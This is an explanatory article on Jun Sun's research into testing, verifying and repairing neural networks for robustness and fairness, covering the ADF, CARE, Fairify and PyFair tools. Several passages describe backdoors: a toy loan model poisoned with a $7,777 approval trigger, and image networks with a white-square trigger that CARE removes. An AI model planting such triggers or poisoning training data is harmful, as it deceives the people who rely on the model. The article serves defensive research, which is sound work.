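# Jun Sun on testing and verifying neural networks for safety and fairness

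## Who is Jun Sun, and what does Sun say AI safety requires?

Jun Sun is a professor of computer science at Singapore Management University (SMU) who works on software engineering, AI safety and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system does what its users require. Sun earned a bachelor's degree (2002) and a PhD (2006) at the National University of Singapore, taught at the Singapore University of Technology and Design from 2010 to 2019, and co-founded the PAT model checker, according to a biography on a conference website, *Jun Sun*. A model checker explores the states a system can reach and reports any that break a stated rule. Sun moved to SMU in 2019, became a full professor in January 2022 and has co-directed its Centre for Research on Intelligent Software Engineering since April 2023, according to Sun's SMU CV, *SUN Jun*.

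Software engineers have long had methods for finding a bug, fixing it and, for some programs, proving that it is gone. In much of his work on AI, Sun studies how far those methods apply to neural networks.

### Why nobody can debug a neural network line by line

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into labels by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Suppose a bank uses one to label loan applications "approve" or "reject". Each application is a row of numbers, such as income, existing debt and perhaps gender coded as 0 or 1. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The last layer produces a score that determines the label. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them in many small steps to bring the network's outputs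 closer to a large set of past decisions.

An invented network with two neurons is small enough to follow by hand. Income and debt are in tens of thousands of dollars:

- neuron A = max(0, income − debt)
- neuron B = max(0, debt − 3 + gender)
- score = A − 2B, and the bank approves the loan if the score is at least 1

An applicant with an income of 5, a debt of 3 and gender 0 gives A = 2 and B = 0. The score is 2, and the bank approves the application. If the same applicant has gender 1, B rises to 1, the score falls to 0 and the bank rejects the application.

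In a conventional program, the bank's policy would be written in the code as rules, and a programmer could trace a wrong rejection to the rule that caused it. A neural network's code consists of the same multiplications and additions whatever the network is for. The policy is instead in the weights, and a large network has billions of them. Each weight affects many decisions, so a change that corrects one applicant's result may make another's wrong.

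Sun described the problem in February 2022 to Alvin Lee, a writer for SMU's research office. When a network gives a wrong result, Sun said, "every neuron is responsible", because every neuron took part in producing it. So Sun proposed to measure which neurons contribute more to wrong results, look for those that do so consistently, and change them. In the loan example, both neurons took part in the rejection, but holding B at zero restores the approval, so B is the one to look at. In a network with thousands of neurons whose effects depend on each other, nobody can work this out by reading the formulas. Sun was tentative about the last step, saying that changing the neurons might "somehow fix the output". The group's later repair methods develop this idea by estimating each neuron's causal effect on a fault.

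Lee's example was Tesla's driver-assistance software. Owners had complained of "phantom braking", in which a car stops for a hazard that does not exist. After Tesla recalled one version of the software in October 2021, complaints rose to 107 in three months, from 34 in the preceding 22 months. Publicity alone can raise complaint counts, so they are weak evidence about what went wrong inside a network, but they fit Lee's point that such systems are hard to fix.

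### Robustness, and the difference between testing and proof

A neural network is robust if small changes to an input do not change its output label. In 2022, Sun gave an example from face recognition. Changing a pixel or two in a photograph of Barack Obama makes no difference that a person can see, but it may cause the network to label the picture Donald Trump.

For the loan network, one could ask whether the first applicant would still be approved if their debt rose or fell by up to $3,000. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs to find failures. A tester might try debts of $27,000, $30,000 and $33,000, get scores of 2.3, 2.0 and 1.1, and see three approvals. The tester has found no fault, but still can't be certain that the applicant would be approved at the debts in between. Testing can find faults, but it can prove there are none only if the tester tries every input.

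Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For any debt between 2.7 and 3.3, neuron A is at least 1.7 and neuron B is at most 0.3, so the score is at least 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1. That is above the cut-off, so the network approves at every debt in the range, including those nobody tested. At a debt of $34,000, just outside the range, the score is 0.8 and the bank rejects. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only debts within the range.

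A robust decision doesn't change when the input changes slightly, but it can still be wrong. A network that approves some applicants and rejects others also has to switch between the two somewhere, so a small change can always flip the decision for applicants close to that point. A robustness requirement therefore has to specify which inputs it covers and how large a change the decision must withstand.

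### Two kinds of fairness, and backdoors

In the loan example, gender is a protected attribute, an input feature that should not affect the decision. Individual fairness requires inputs that differ only in protected attributes to receive the same output. The toy network fails this requirement because it approves the applicant above with gender 0 and rejects the same applicant with gender 1. An input whose label changes when only its protected attributes change is called a discriminatory sample. Searching for such samples is a form of testing, and Sun's group has worked on it since at least 2020.

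Group fairness requires that the share of favourable outputs differ between groups by no more than a set threshold. If the bank approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, and the threshold is ten percentage points, the network fails.

Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. A network that never receives gender as an input satisfies individual fairness automatically, but it may still approve men and women at very different rates if their incomes differ in the data. In the other direction, a bank could equalise the two rates by being lenient to high-earning men and to low-earning women, and then a great many applicants would get a different answer if only their gender changed. Someone who certifies a network as "fair" has to specify which property they proved. (Sun's older papers on PAT use "fairness" in a third, unrelated sense, for an assumption about how a system with several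 processes gives each its turn.)

A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Someone who prepares the bank's training data could add a few hundred applications for exactly $7,777 and label every one "approve". The trained network would treat ordinary applicants normally but approve anyone who knew to ask for that amount. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since a tester has no reason to try $7,777. Sun told Lee that planting such malicious neurons is "pretty easy", and gave the example of a face-recognition system that accepts an outsider as a member of staff. Many organisations face this risk because they adopt an open-source network to save the cost of building one, and so rely on training they did not see.

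### The Science of Certified AI Systems

Sun's main answer to these problems is a research project, "The Science of Certified AI Systems", in which "certified" means backed by a mathematical guarantee and not only by test results. According to Sun's Singapore Management University (SMU) CV, Singapore's Ministry of Education awarded the project a Tier 3 grant of S$9,340,776 in 2021, with Sun as principal investigator and the SMU computer scientists David Lo and Jiang Lingxiao as co-investigators.

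Lee quoted the proposal in an August 2025 article for the university. The proposal's first aim is to build a scientific foundation on abstraction, causality and interpretability. All three are familiar in the analysis of ordinary programs, but the proposers argue that they "must be re-invented formally" for neural networks.

Abstraction leaves out detail that isn't needed to answer a question. Lee's example is a function that computes the area of a circle without showing the person who calls it how it uses pi and the radius. The ranges in the loan proof are also an abstraction, since they replace each neuron's exact value with a lower and an upper limit. A trained network has no ready-made abstractions, because although it may have learned to recognise a circle, nobody can point to a line of code that does this.

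Lee also uses a loan example to explain causality. A model approves a car loan for one applicant over 50 and rejects another 50-year-old. The difference might come from a recent speeding ticket or a stay at an eye hospital, which the model has learned to associate with bad outcomes in its data. The cause of a decision in an ordinary program is a condition that someone wrote, but in a network it is a correlation, so an analyst has to work out which inputs and neurons actually changed the result. The example also shows a gap in individual fairness, because a history of eye treatment may correlate with age, and a check that changes only the applicant's age will miss this.

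Interpretability is whether a person can understand how the software reached its output. Without it, for instance, the bank's loan officer could not give a rejected applicant a truthful reason.

The researchers plan to use this foundation to build tools (testing engines, debuggers and verifiers), set certification standards for different levels of quality control, and recommend processes for developing AI systems. In 2022 Sun promised toolkits that owners could use to check whether a network is robust and whether it may contain backdoors, along with software to repair it. Sun made a narrower claim about certification, saying that the project could certify a network as "free of certain attacks". A proof that altering a few pixels cannot change a label, for example, does not show that the network has no backdoors.

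The plan for development processes follows from Sun's point in the same interview that people collect the data on which networks train, so a secure system also depends on how those people work. The bank, for example, could not discover by analysing weights that its clerks had mislabelled a tenth of the old loan files. Sun wanted experts to have instructions for collecting and cleaning data and for testing the system, and to "follow rigid protocols".

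Yang Zhou, a researcher who works with Lo on this part of the project, told Lee that the job is to learn what problems developers have when they build AI into real software, and to collect good practices from researchers and practitioners. One resulting recommendation is to write well-structured documentation for open-source models so that others can integrate them into their own systems. This advice is useful but very different from a proof, and a certification standard that covers both will have to distinguish between them.

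### What Sun has written since 2023

In *Research Statement*, dated 23 December, Sun (2023) gave three reasons for working on AI safety. The first was intellectual, as Sun finds the contest between learned systems, such as large language models, and constructed ones, such as traditional programs, "simply inspiring". The second was relevance, as people put AI to more and more uses. The third was that AI offers formal methods, Sun's own field, a large set of real systems with properties worth checking, including robustness, fairness and privacy, and success in checking them would prove the methods useful. Sun also wrote that software and AI can affect society in ways that could be "good or bad or horrifying", and that their builders' task is to make them trustworthy.

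In the same statement, Sun wrote that after decades of work, formal methods remain limited to small systems, apart from a few large ones that took years of dedicated effort.

This is no longer true of ordinary software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points for fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude's proofs establish that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical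 model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They extend the check from sampled inputs to all inputs below that limit, just as the earlier example went from three sampled debts to the whole range between them.

In 2023, Sun argued that experienced programmers solve analysis problems that are impossible in theory, because they learn from many sources what a program is supposed to do. Sun also argued that a tool would need state-of-the-art machine learning to match them.

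But Anthropic's result concerns ordinary software, which differs from neural networks in more than size. Anyone can state the requirement that a program not crash, for almost any program, but nobody can write down the correct decision for every possible loan applicant. If a bank could do that, it would not need a trained network. People who verify neural networks therefore work with narrower properties that they can state exactly, such as robustness within a range or individual fairness.

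In 2023 Sun listed AI safety last of three research areas and called it new. By the end of 2024, Sun (2024), in *Research Statement*, had put it first and divided it into evaluating the safety and security of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), improving AI systems, and establishing frameworks for certifying them. The same week as that statement, Sun gave a talk titled *Towards Safe Large Language Models* in a Huawei forum at a software engineering conference. Sun (2025), in *Research Statement*, dated 2 December, kept the three aims almost word for word. Ten of the 31 publications selected in that statement mention large language models in their titles, compared with none of the thirteen Sun selected in 2023.

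In both later statements, Sun also asks a question about Sun's other field, whether AI could soon replace human programmers. Sun's group is studying this because the answer could affect millions of software engineers, but Sun makes no forecast in the 2025 statement. The public sources consulted contain no statement by Sun on regulation, catastrophic risk or a pause in AI development.

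## How does the group find unfair decisions in a network, and can it repair them?

Before Sun's publications turned mostly to large language models, the group worked mainly on small classifiers like the loan network. In 2020, Sun and co-authors introduced Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), a testing method that finds large numbers of discriminatory samples for a network. In 2022, they introduced CARE (causality-based repair), which changes some of a network's weights and usually reduces a fault without eliminating it. Other researchers have since published methods that do better in their own comparisons.

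### How ADF searches

A tester could look for unfair decisions by inventing loan applicants at random, switching each one's gender and checking whether the decision changes. Most attempts would be wasted, because few applicants are close to the cut-off between approval and rejection. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) reach the cut-off sooner by following the network's gradient, which measures how much, and in which direction, the output changes when each input rises slightly. The paper, whose first author is Peixin Zhang of Zhejiang University, extends ADF from tables to text.

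ADF's global phase starts from a real record and looks for a first discriminatory sample nearby:

1. Try every other value of the protected attributes. If the label changes, the record is a discriminatory sample and the search stops.
2. Otherwise, keep the altered copy whose output score differs most from the original's. This copy is the record's twin.
3. Calculate how the network's error changes with each input, once for the record and once for the twin.
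4. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, move that attribute one step in the direction that increases the error, in both records. Leave protected attributes alone.
5. Return any impossible value to its permitted range and start again, up to ten times.

In the loan network, an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2.5 scores 2.5 with gender 0 and 1.5 with gender 1, so the bank approves the loan in either case. A higher debt or a lower income reduces both scores. After a step of 0.5 in each, the income is 4.5, the debt is 3, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The bank now approves the applicant with gender 0 and rejects the one with gender 1.

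Zhang and colleagues work through a record from Census Income, a dataset for predicting whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Each record has 13 numerical codes, and the ninth is gender (1 for male, 0 for female):

- Record: [4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 40, 100]
- Printed direction: [0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, **1**, 0, 0, 1, −1]
- Result: [4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 41, 39]

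After just one step, the network gives this man and the matching woman different labels. The step raises weekly working hours from 40 to 41. It also subtracts 1 from the last code, native country, which starts at 100, meaning "missing". The result, 99, matches no country, so ADF resets it to 39, the highest valid code.

The printed direction contains a 1 for gender, which is probably a misprint, since the algorithm excludes protected attributes. Adding 1 to the twin's gender would make the two records identical, but the twin still has gender 0 in the next step of the example.

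The local phase searches for more cases around each discriminatory sample. The two labels must now stay different, so ADF favors changes to attributes with little influence on the score. For each unprotected attribute, it adds the sizes of the two gradients, takes the reciprocal of the sum and scales the results into probabilities. It then uses these probabilities to draw an attribute, which it moves one step up or down at random. In the example, working hours have a 0.612 probability of being drawn, and lowering them from 41 back to 40 produces a second discriminatory sample.

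### How many cases ADF finds

Zhang and colleagues tested ADF on 22 benchmarks, each pairing a network with a protected attribute. Six use three tabular datasets (Census Income, German Credit and Bank Marketing), and 16 use two collections of online comments that networks label as toxic or not. On the tabular data, they compared ADF with two earlier tools. AEQUITAS starts with random inputs and learns a single set of probabilities for choosing which attribute to change. Symbolic Generation approximates the network with a decision tree and solves for inputs that follow different branches. Neither tool works on text, so for the comments they compared ADF with random word replacement.

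On tabular data, ADF found an average of 24.95 times as many discriminatory samples as AEQUITAS across six benchmarks, with ratios ranging from 6 to 43. When the samples from all six benchmarks are added together, the ratio is about 17. Within 500 seconds, ADF found 6.5 times as many as Symbolic Generation, and on text it found 2.68 times as many as random replacement.

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that ADF tried "9.62 times more" inputs than AEQUITAS on tabular data, but in their introduction they say 8 times more. Their results table shows 9.62 times *as many*, which is 8.62 times more, so both figures describe the same result.

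To make the networks fairer, Zhang and colleagues added a random 5 per cent of ADF's discriminatory samples to the training data and retrained. On tabular data, the share of randomly generated people who were discriminatory samples fell by an average of 57.2 per cent. For age in German Credit, it fell from 27.93 to 12.05 per cent, so about one generated applicant in eight could still get a different answer if only their age changed. Retraining with AEQUITAS's far smaller collection reduced the share by an average of 45.1 per cent, so ADF's extra samples helped much less than their number suggests.

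Because random words rarely form a sentence, Zhang and colleagues used ADF to generate a fresh set of discriminatory samples for text. After retraining, 60.2 per cent of these samples no longer changed label. Certified training, which trains a network against a calculated limit on the effect of word changes, reached 61.0 per cent.

### Unrealistic people and hidden weights

Some of the people ADF invents could not exist. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) object that such methods may produce a loan for a 10-year-old, and so measure inaccurately how fair a network is to real applicants. Their tool first trains a generative network to imitate the real records, then searches its outputs for people near the cut-off. In one-hour runs, it found 86,065 to 261,504 discriminatory samples per benchmark, compared with 3,979 to 12,078 for ADF, and its invented people matched the real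 data more closely. Nasiri (2025) repeats the objection to ADF and similar tools in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*.

Some of the samples ADF generates are unrealistic. In one census record, a missing country became country 39 because of the limits on the code. In one comment, ADF replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies", chosen from the ten nearest words, which also included "Nazis", "Muslims" and "Germans". The result is a comment about different people, not a paraphrase. An unrealistic sample still proves that the network uses the protected attribute somewhere, but the number of such samples is a poor measure of how often the network harms real people.

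ADF also needs the network's weights to calculate gradients, and an outside auditor may not have them. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates each gradient from outputs alone, using (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h, where f is the network's output and h is a small change to one input. For f(x) = x² at x = 2, h = 0.001 gives an estimate of 4.001, and the true gradient is 4. On 14 benchmarks, there was no statistically significant difference between MAFT and ADF in the number of discriminatory samples they found, and MAFT was 70.77 per cent faster.

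MAFT is fast because it builds on EIDIG, a faster successor to ADF. It was 15.91 per cent slower than EIDIG, which is roughly how much working without the network's weights slows it down. MAFT still needs the network's output probabilities to estimate a gradient, so it could not do so if a bank returned only "approve" or "reject".

These tools only test a network, so they can't put an upper limit on how many unfair decisions remain undetected. ADF found 256,980 discriminatory samples for age in one census network, and there may be millions more. Zhang and colleagues used random sampling to measure the effect of retraining. This method estimates how often a network discriminates, but only among made-up people generated in the same way.

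### How CARE changes the neurons behind a fault

Retraining adjusts the whole network and can take a lot of computation. CARE instead finds the neurons that contribute most to a fault and changes only those, an idea Sun described in 2022.

In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Bing Sun, Jun Sun and colleagues (2022) define a neuron's causal attribution as E[y | do(x = β)], the average fault y over many sampled inputs when their method, CARE, holds neuron x at the value β. For fairness, y is the difference in score between two people who differ only in a protected attribute. For a backdoor, y is the score of the label that the attacker wants. CARE calculates the attribution for every hidden neuron, ranks the neurons and selects the top 10 per cent.

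It then uses particle swarm search to look for better weights. Each of 20 "particles" is a complete set of weights for the selected neurons. In every round, a particle with position x and velocity v moves as follows:

v ← 0.8v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. The best position is the one with the lowest value of

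(1 − α) × fault + α × (1 − accuracy).

With α at 0.8, losing one percentage point of accuracy counts as much as four points of fault.

The paper's worked example is a Census Income network with 139 neurons. Its rates of predicting a high income for men and for women differ by 1.30 percentage points. This exceeds the limit of 1 point, which Bing Sun and colleagues say is probably too strict for real use. CARE selected 13 neurons and stopped after 17 rounds. The gap fell to 0.7 points, but accuracy also fell from 0.88 to 0.86, or about two more wrong predictions per hundred people.

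Bing Sun and colleagues repaired nine networks in all:

| Network | Neurons | Fault | Before | After | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 139 | Gap by race | 4.31% | 1.19% | 0.88 → 0.85 |
| Census Income | 139 | Gap by age | 3.31% | 2.30% | 0.88 → 0.86 |
| Census Income | 139 | Gap by gender | 1.30% | 0.70% | 0.88 → 0.86 |
| German Credit | 146 | Gap by age | 6.59% | 0.05% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
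| German Credit | 146 | Gap by gender | 5.24% | 3.74% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Bank Marketing | 143 | Gap by age | 5.44% | 0.28% | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| Traffic signs | 107,595 | Backdoor success | 98.08% | 0% | 0.966 → 0.965 |
| Handwritten digits | 31,610 | Backdoor success | 98.68% | under 1% | 0.991 → 0.987 |
| Clothing | 67,226 | Backdoor success | 99.77% | 0.07% | 0.914 → 0.920 |
| ACAS Xu N2,9 | 305 | Safety violations | 100% | 0.65% | not given |
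| ACAS Xu N3,3 | 305 | Safety violations | 100% | 0% | not given |
| ACAS Xu N1,9 | 305 | Safety violations | 100% | 0.01% | not given |

After repair with CARE, three of the six fairness gaps were still above the 1 per cent limit that Bing Sun and colleagues set, although they write that CARE repaired every network. CARE reduced the gaps by 61.9 per cent on average, compared with 45.1 per cent for an earlier method based on Markov chains. The results may be uneven partly because the "fault" in CARE's search formula is the share of discriminatory samples, which measures individual fairness, while the gaps in the table measure group fairness.

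The 100 per cent accuracy on German Credit was probably measured on records used to train the network, since nobody can predict credit risk without error. Mengdi Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, trained a similar network on the same dataset, with 30 per cent of the records set aside for testing, and got 63.3 per cent accuracy. If the 100 per cent figure does come from training records, it can't show whether the repair harmed predictions for new applicants.

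The backdoor results look much stronger, and the networks are far larger, but CARE searched only their last few layers, not the convolutional layers that pick out shapes and textures. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. CARE was not given this square, so it worked from an approximate trigger that it reconstructed from the network. Bing Sun and colleagues also used the reconstructed trigger to measure success, so the table does not directly show how the repaired networks respond to the original square.

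### Does the causal ranking find the right neurons?

The loan network shows a problem with CARE's ranking. Holding neuron B at any fixed value removes the effect of gender, so B's causal attribution is zero. Holding neuron A fixed leaves the whole gap in place. If the highest values come first, CARE would select A, although B is the neuron that uses gender. Support for the ranking therefore has to come from experiments.

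Bing Sun and colleagues repeated their repairs with randomly chosen neurons. This cut the success of the backdoor attacks by an average of 6.4 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent for the neurons CARE selected. For fairness, the main benefit of CARE's ranking is that it protects accuracy. Repairing random neurons closed more of the gaps (about 74 per cent, against 62 for CARE), but accuracy fell by about 12 points, compared with less than 2 for CARE.

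### Why a violation rate below 1 per cent is not a proof

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five sensor readings and chooses among five manoeuvres. Earlier researchers had found that some of the networks break safety properties, which are rules that must hold for every input in a stated range.

For each of three networks, Bing Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 inputs on which the network broke a rule. After repair, the first network still broke the rule on 65 of its inputs, the second on none and the third on one. The rule must hold for every input, so at least two of the three repaired networks are still unsafe by this standard.

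The third may be safe, but 10,000 sampled inputs cannot prove it, just as three sampled debts could not in the loan example. The repair could also have created new violations where the original network behaved correctly. Bing Sun and colleagues checked 10,000 inputs that the original network handled correctly and found no violations. This is good evidence that new faults are rare, but it doesn't rule them out.

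### What followed

*TESTSGD* (2022), from Sun's group, searches for rules that pick out disadvantaged or favoured subgroups. It found such subgroups in all eight models tested, and one model was much less likely to label Hispanic men over 40 as high-risk offenders. Mengdi Zhang and Sun found that existing fairness methods made group fairness worse in 18 of 90 cases and proposed using causal analysis to choose a method for each network.

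Other researchers continued the search for neurons responsible for unfair decisions. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a tool that switches single neurons on or off and measures the effect on discrimination. *FairFLRep* (2025) applies fairness constraints twice, first to locate the weights that contribute most to unfair behaviour and then to correct them.

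The most direct challenge to CARE is *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, by Xinyu Sun, Chen and colleagues (April 2026). They argue that many search-based methods cannot locate the cause of a defect precisely, and therefore search inefficiently or produce poor repairs. They add that particle swarm search often performs poorly when the effects of weights depend on one another. Jingyi Wang, a co-author of ADF, also co-authored this paper.

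Their tool, SHARPEN, ranks layers and then neurons by approximate Shapley values, which in game theory measure how much each member of a team adds to the result. It then samples many changes to the weights, learns which ones work well together and focuses its next samples on those.

Xinyu Sun and colleagues score each repair by the percentage reduction in the fault minus the percentage loss of accuracy, so a repair that removes the fault without losing accuracy scores 100. Against three kinds of backdoor, CARE averaged 92.18 on one image network and 90.09 on another, while SHARPEN averaged 97.77 and 104.60 (the second score exceeds 100 because accuracy rose). On a third network, which takes larger images, CARE scored −1.36 and SHARPEN 86.61. CARE ran for about 11 hours on that network with almost no effect on the backdoors, whereas SHARPEN took three minutes. In the fairness tests, SHARPEN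 averaged 76.21, and neither CARE nor ADF scored above 41.73.

The backdoor comparison is not quite even, because SHARPEN finds the affected neurons by comparing the attacked network with a clean copy from before the attack, which CARE does not need. An organisation that had a clean copy could use it instead of repairing the attacked network. The difference in running time is harder to dismiss, because a method that needs 11 hours for one image classifier is unlikely to be practical for a much larger model. Xinyu Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values also take a lot of computation to estimate for very large models, and they leave language models to future work.

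## What can be proved about a neural network, and at what cost?

ADF and CARE can find thousands of unfair decisions and remove many of them, but neither can show that none are left. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a property, such as fairness, holds for every input in a stated range. It returns "verified" if it proves the property, "falsified" if it finds an input that violates it, and "undecided" if it runs out of time or its estimates are too rough to tell.

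In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) collected 25 networks trained on Census Income, German Credit or Bank Marketing and ran a verifier for individual fairness on each for 30 minutes. It showed that 19 violated the property, left six undecided and verified none.

### Why fairness is hard to verify

The robustness proof for the loan network covered one applicant and a small range of debts. A proof of individual fairness has to cover every possible applicant, and because individual fairness compares two people, the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once. Each hidden neuron either outputs zero or passes its sum on, so there can be up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Biswas and Rajan gave the 25 unmodified networks to a standard solver with a limit of 30 hours, and it reached an answer for only one.

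Their tool, Fairify, divides the possible inputs into partitions and removes the neurons that always output zero within each one. In the loan network, neuron B is max(0, debt − 3 + gender), so it is zero for everyone with a debt of at most 2, regardless of gender. Fairify could delete B for this partition, leaving score = A. Since A does not depend on gender, this proves the network fair for these applicants. Among people with larger debts, the solver would find the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, whose result depends on gender. This one case is enough to show that the network as a whole is not fair.

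Proving a network fair means certifying every partition of its inputs, while a single unfair pair in any partition is enough to disprove it. Fairify split the census inputs into 16,000 partitions and got through between 8 and 741 of them in half an hour, so it could not have verified a census network in that time even if the network was fair. On one small German Credit network, GC4, it finished all 201 partitions, certified 199 and found unfair pairs in the other two. A bank could use a partial result like this to decide which applications a person should review.

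With an hour per network and smaller partitions, Fairify falsified three of the six undecided networks. Huang, Hong and Yu (2024), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, then found unfair pairs in two of the other three. This leaves only GC5, a German Credit network with 138 neurons, for which neither team has a counterexample or a proof. The missing "verified" results therefore have a simple explanation in most cases, which is that the networks are unfair. (The teams disagree about GC4, where Huang and colleagues found no unfair pair.)

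Huang and colleagues' tool, PyFair, joins two copies of a network into one, which outputs 1 if the copies give different labels. It runs the combined network on an input and records the pattern of neurons that output zero. A solver then looks for an input that would change this pattern, and PyFair repeats the process until it finds an unfair pair or has no patterns left to try. If all the network's neurons use max(0, sum), running out of patterns proves that the network is fair.

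PyFair also found unfair pairs in a census network that its owners had retrained with ADF's samples, which fits the earlier evidence that retraining reduces discrimination without ending it. PyFair was less successful at proving fairness. Huang and colleagues made five German Credit networks fair by setting every weight on the protected attribute to zero, so the weights alone were enough to show that all five were fair. Given 30 minutes per network, PyFair verified the two with 23 and 24 neurons, but not the three with 64 to 138.

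### Estimating group fairness with a Markov chain

Group fairness compares rates, so a verifier can estimate it from samples. Bing Sun, Jun Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, do this with a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. For gender in Census Income, the states are a starting point, "male", "female" and the two income labels. Their method has four steps:

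1. Generate random people and record the states that each one passes through.
2. Estimate the probability of moving from state p to state q as the number of moves from p to q divided by all moves out of p.
3. Continue until a formula shows that every state has enough samples.
4. Calculate each group's probability of reaching a given label, and compare the largest difference with the threshold.

The network gave label 1 to 84.83 per cent of the generated women and 87.96 per cent of the men. It passed because the gap of 3.13 percentage points is below the threshold of 10. Networks passed seven of eight such checks, failing only the one for age on German Credit, where the gap was 16.83 points. The checks took a few seconds on tabular data and about half an hour on a network that processes comments.

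The guarantee is "probably approximately correct". With the settings in these experiments, the estimated gap should be within one percentage point of the true gap with at least 90 per cent probability. This is weaker than a proof from Fairify, which holds with certainty.

The reported sample sizes also look too small for this guarantee. For gender in the census data, Bing Sun and colleagues used 2,850 generated people, but their own formula gives about 100,000 at the stated accuracy. By a standard calculation, 2,850 people give a margin of error of about two percentage points, not one, at 90 per cent confidence. The eight verdicts are probably still right, since every gap was more than two points from the threshold.

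A larger problem is that the guarantee may not hold for real applicants. On the tabular datasets, Bing Sun and colleagues drew each feature independently and uniformly from its range, so the generated men and women had the same spread of occupations and working hours. Real men and women differ in both, so the gap among real applicants may be much larger or smaller. A bank would need to sample from its actual applicants, which the method allows.

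With only groups and labels as states, the chain does no more than count labels in each group. It becomes more useful when it includes hidden neurons, because it can then help to locate the cause of a gap. Bing Sun and colleagues divide a neuron's values into ranges, and for each range they multiply three numbers:

- the probability that a generated person reaches it
- the probability of the label in question after reaching it
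- the largest difference between groups in the probability of reaching it

The sum over all ranges is the neuron's sensitivity. Suppose that incomes and debts in the loan network are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Neuron A is then above zero for half of each gender, so the third number is zero and so is A's sensitivity. Neuron B is above zero for 80 per cent of people with gender 1 and 70 per cent of those with gender 0, so its sensitivity is positive. This measure therefore picks out B, the neuron that uses gender, whereas CARE's later ranking would pick A.

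It works less well for input features. Bing Sun and colleagues report that capital gain contributed most to the gender gap in the census network. But they generated the capital gain values independently of gender, so any difference between men and women in that feature was probably due to chance.

They repair a network by adjusting the weights of its most sensitive neurons, using the same kind of particle swarm search as CARE. This reduced the age gap in German Credit from 16.83 to 11.25 points, still above the threshold, and lowered accuracy from 100 to 94.5 per cent.

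### Building a network that is fair from the start

Verification does not make an unfair network fairer. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Ruihan Zhang and Sun (2025) try to avoid this problem by starting with a fair network and training it in a way that keeps it fair.

A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same output, but it can hardly learn. Zhang and Sun therefore give every weight a tiny random value, such as plus or minus e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.000045), and use Fairify to verify that the network is fair. Fairify verified all six starting networks, in 2.3 to 38.1 minutes. The networks were 55.6 to 75.6 per cent accurate.

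Zhang and Sun contrast this with a trained census network on which, they write, Fairify spent 178.1 minutes and falsified 15 partitions. They misread Biswas and Rajan's results, in which Fairify certified those 15 partitions as fair and 178 is the average number of seconds per partition. Trained networks may still be harder to verify, but this example is weaker evidence for that than Zhang and Sun suggest.

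Training then uses randomised response, a technique that survey researchers developed to protect people who answer sensitive questions. Each time the training procedure reads a record, it keeps the true protected value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values and γ controls the amount of noise. Otherwise it substitutes one of the other values at random. With two genders, γ = 0 gives p = 0.5, so the recorded gender is a coin toss. With γ = 2, p is about 0.88. Zhang and Sun choose γ before training by solving equations that make certain average gradients zero.

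The proof follows the difference between the outputs for two people who differ only in the protected attribute:

g = f(x, s₁) − f(x, s₂)

x stands for the other features, and s₁ and s₂ are two values of the protected attribute. In a fair network, g is zero. Zhang and Sun argue that an update keeps g at zero if each weight's gradients either add up to zero over all protected values or are the same for every value.

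For example, a network might score loan applicants with the formula score = v × income + w × gender, where gender is −1 or +1 and w starts at zero. The gradient of the score with respect to w equals the gender, so the gradients for the two genders add up to zero. Ordinary training would push w away from zero if men in the training data repaid their loans more often than women, but the pushes cancel out on average if a coin toss decides each recorded gender.

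The pushes rarely cancel out exactly. Suppose each record in a batch of 64, the size Zhang and Sun used, pushes w up or down with a strength of 1. The average push then has a standard deviation of 0.125. With their learning rate of 0.01, w typically moves by about 0.00125, and the scores for the two genders then differ by 0.0025. An applicant that close to the cut-off would get a different decision if only their gender changed. Few real applicants may be that close, but the property has to hold for every possible applicant.

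Zhang and Sun allow for this by bounding the probability of a large deviation. The bound falls as the sample grows but never reaches zero, so in their theorem they describe the updated network as "expected" to be fair. In the proposition that follows, they write "guaranteed", which the theorem doesn't support. Their proof also assumes that each update is small enough for a linear approximation, and it starts from equal outputs. Fairify proves only that the labels are equal, and two slightly different scores can get the same label if they fall on the same side of the cut-off.

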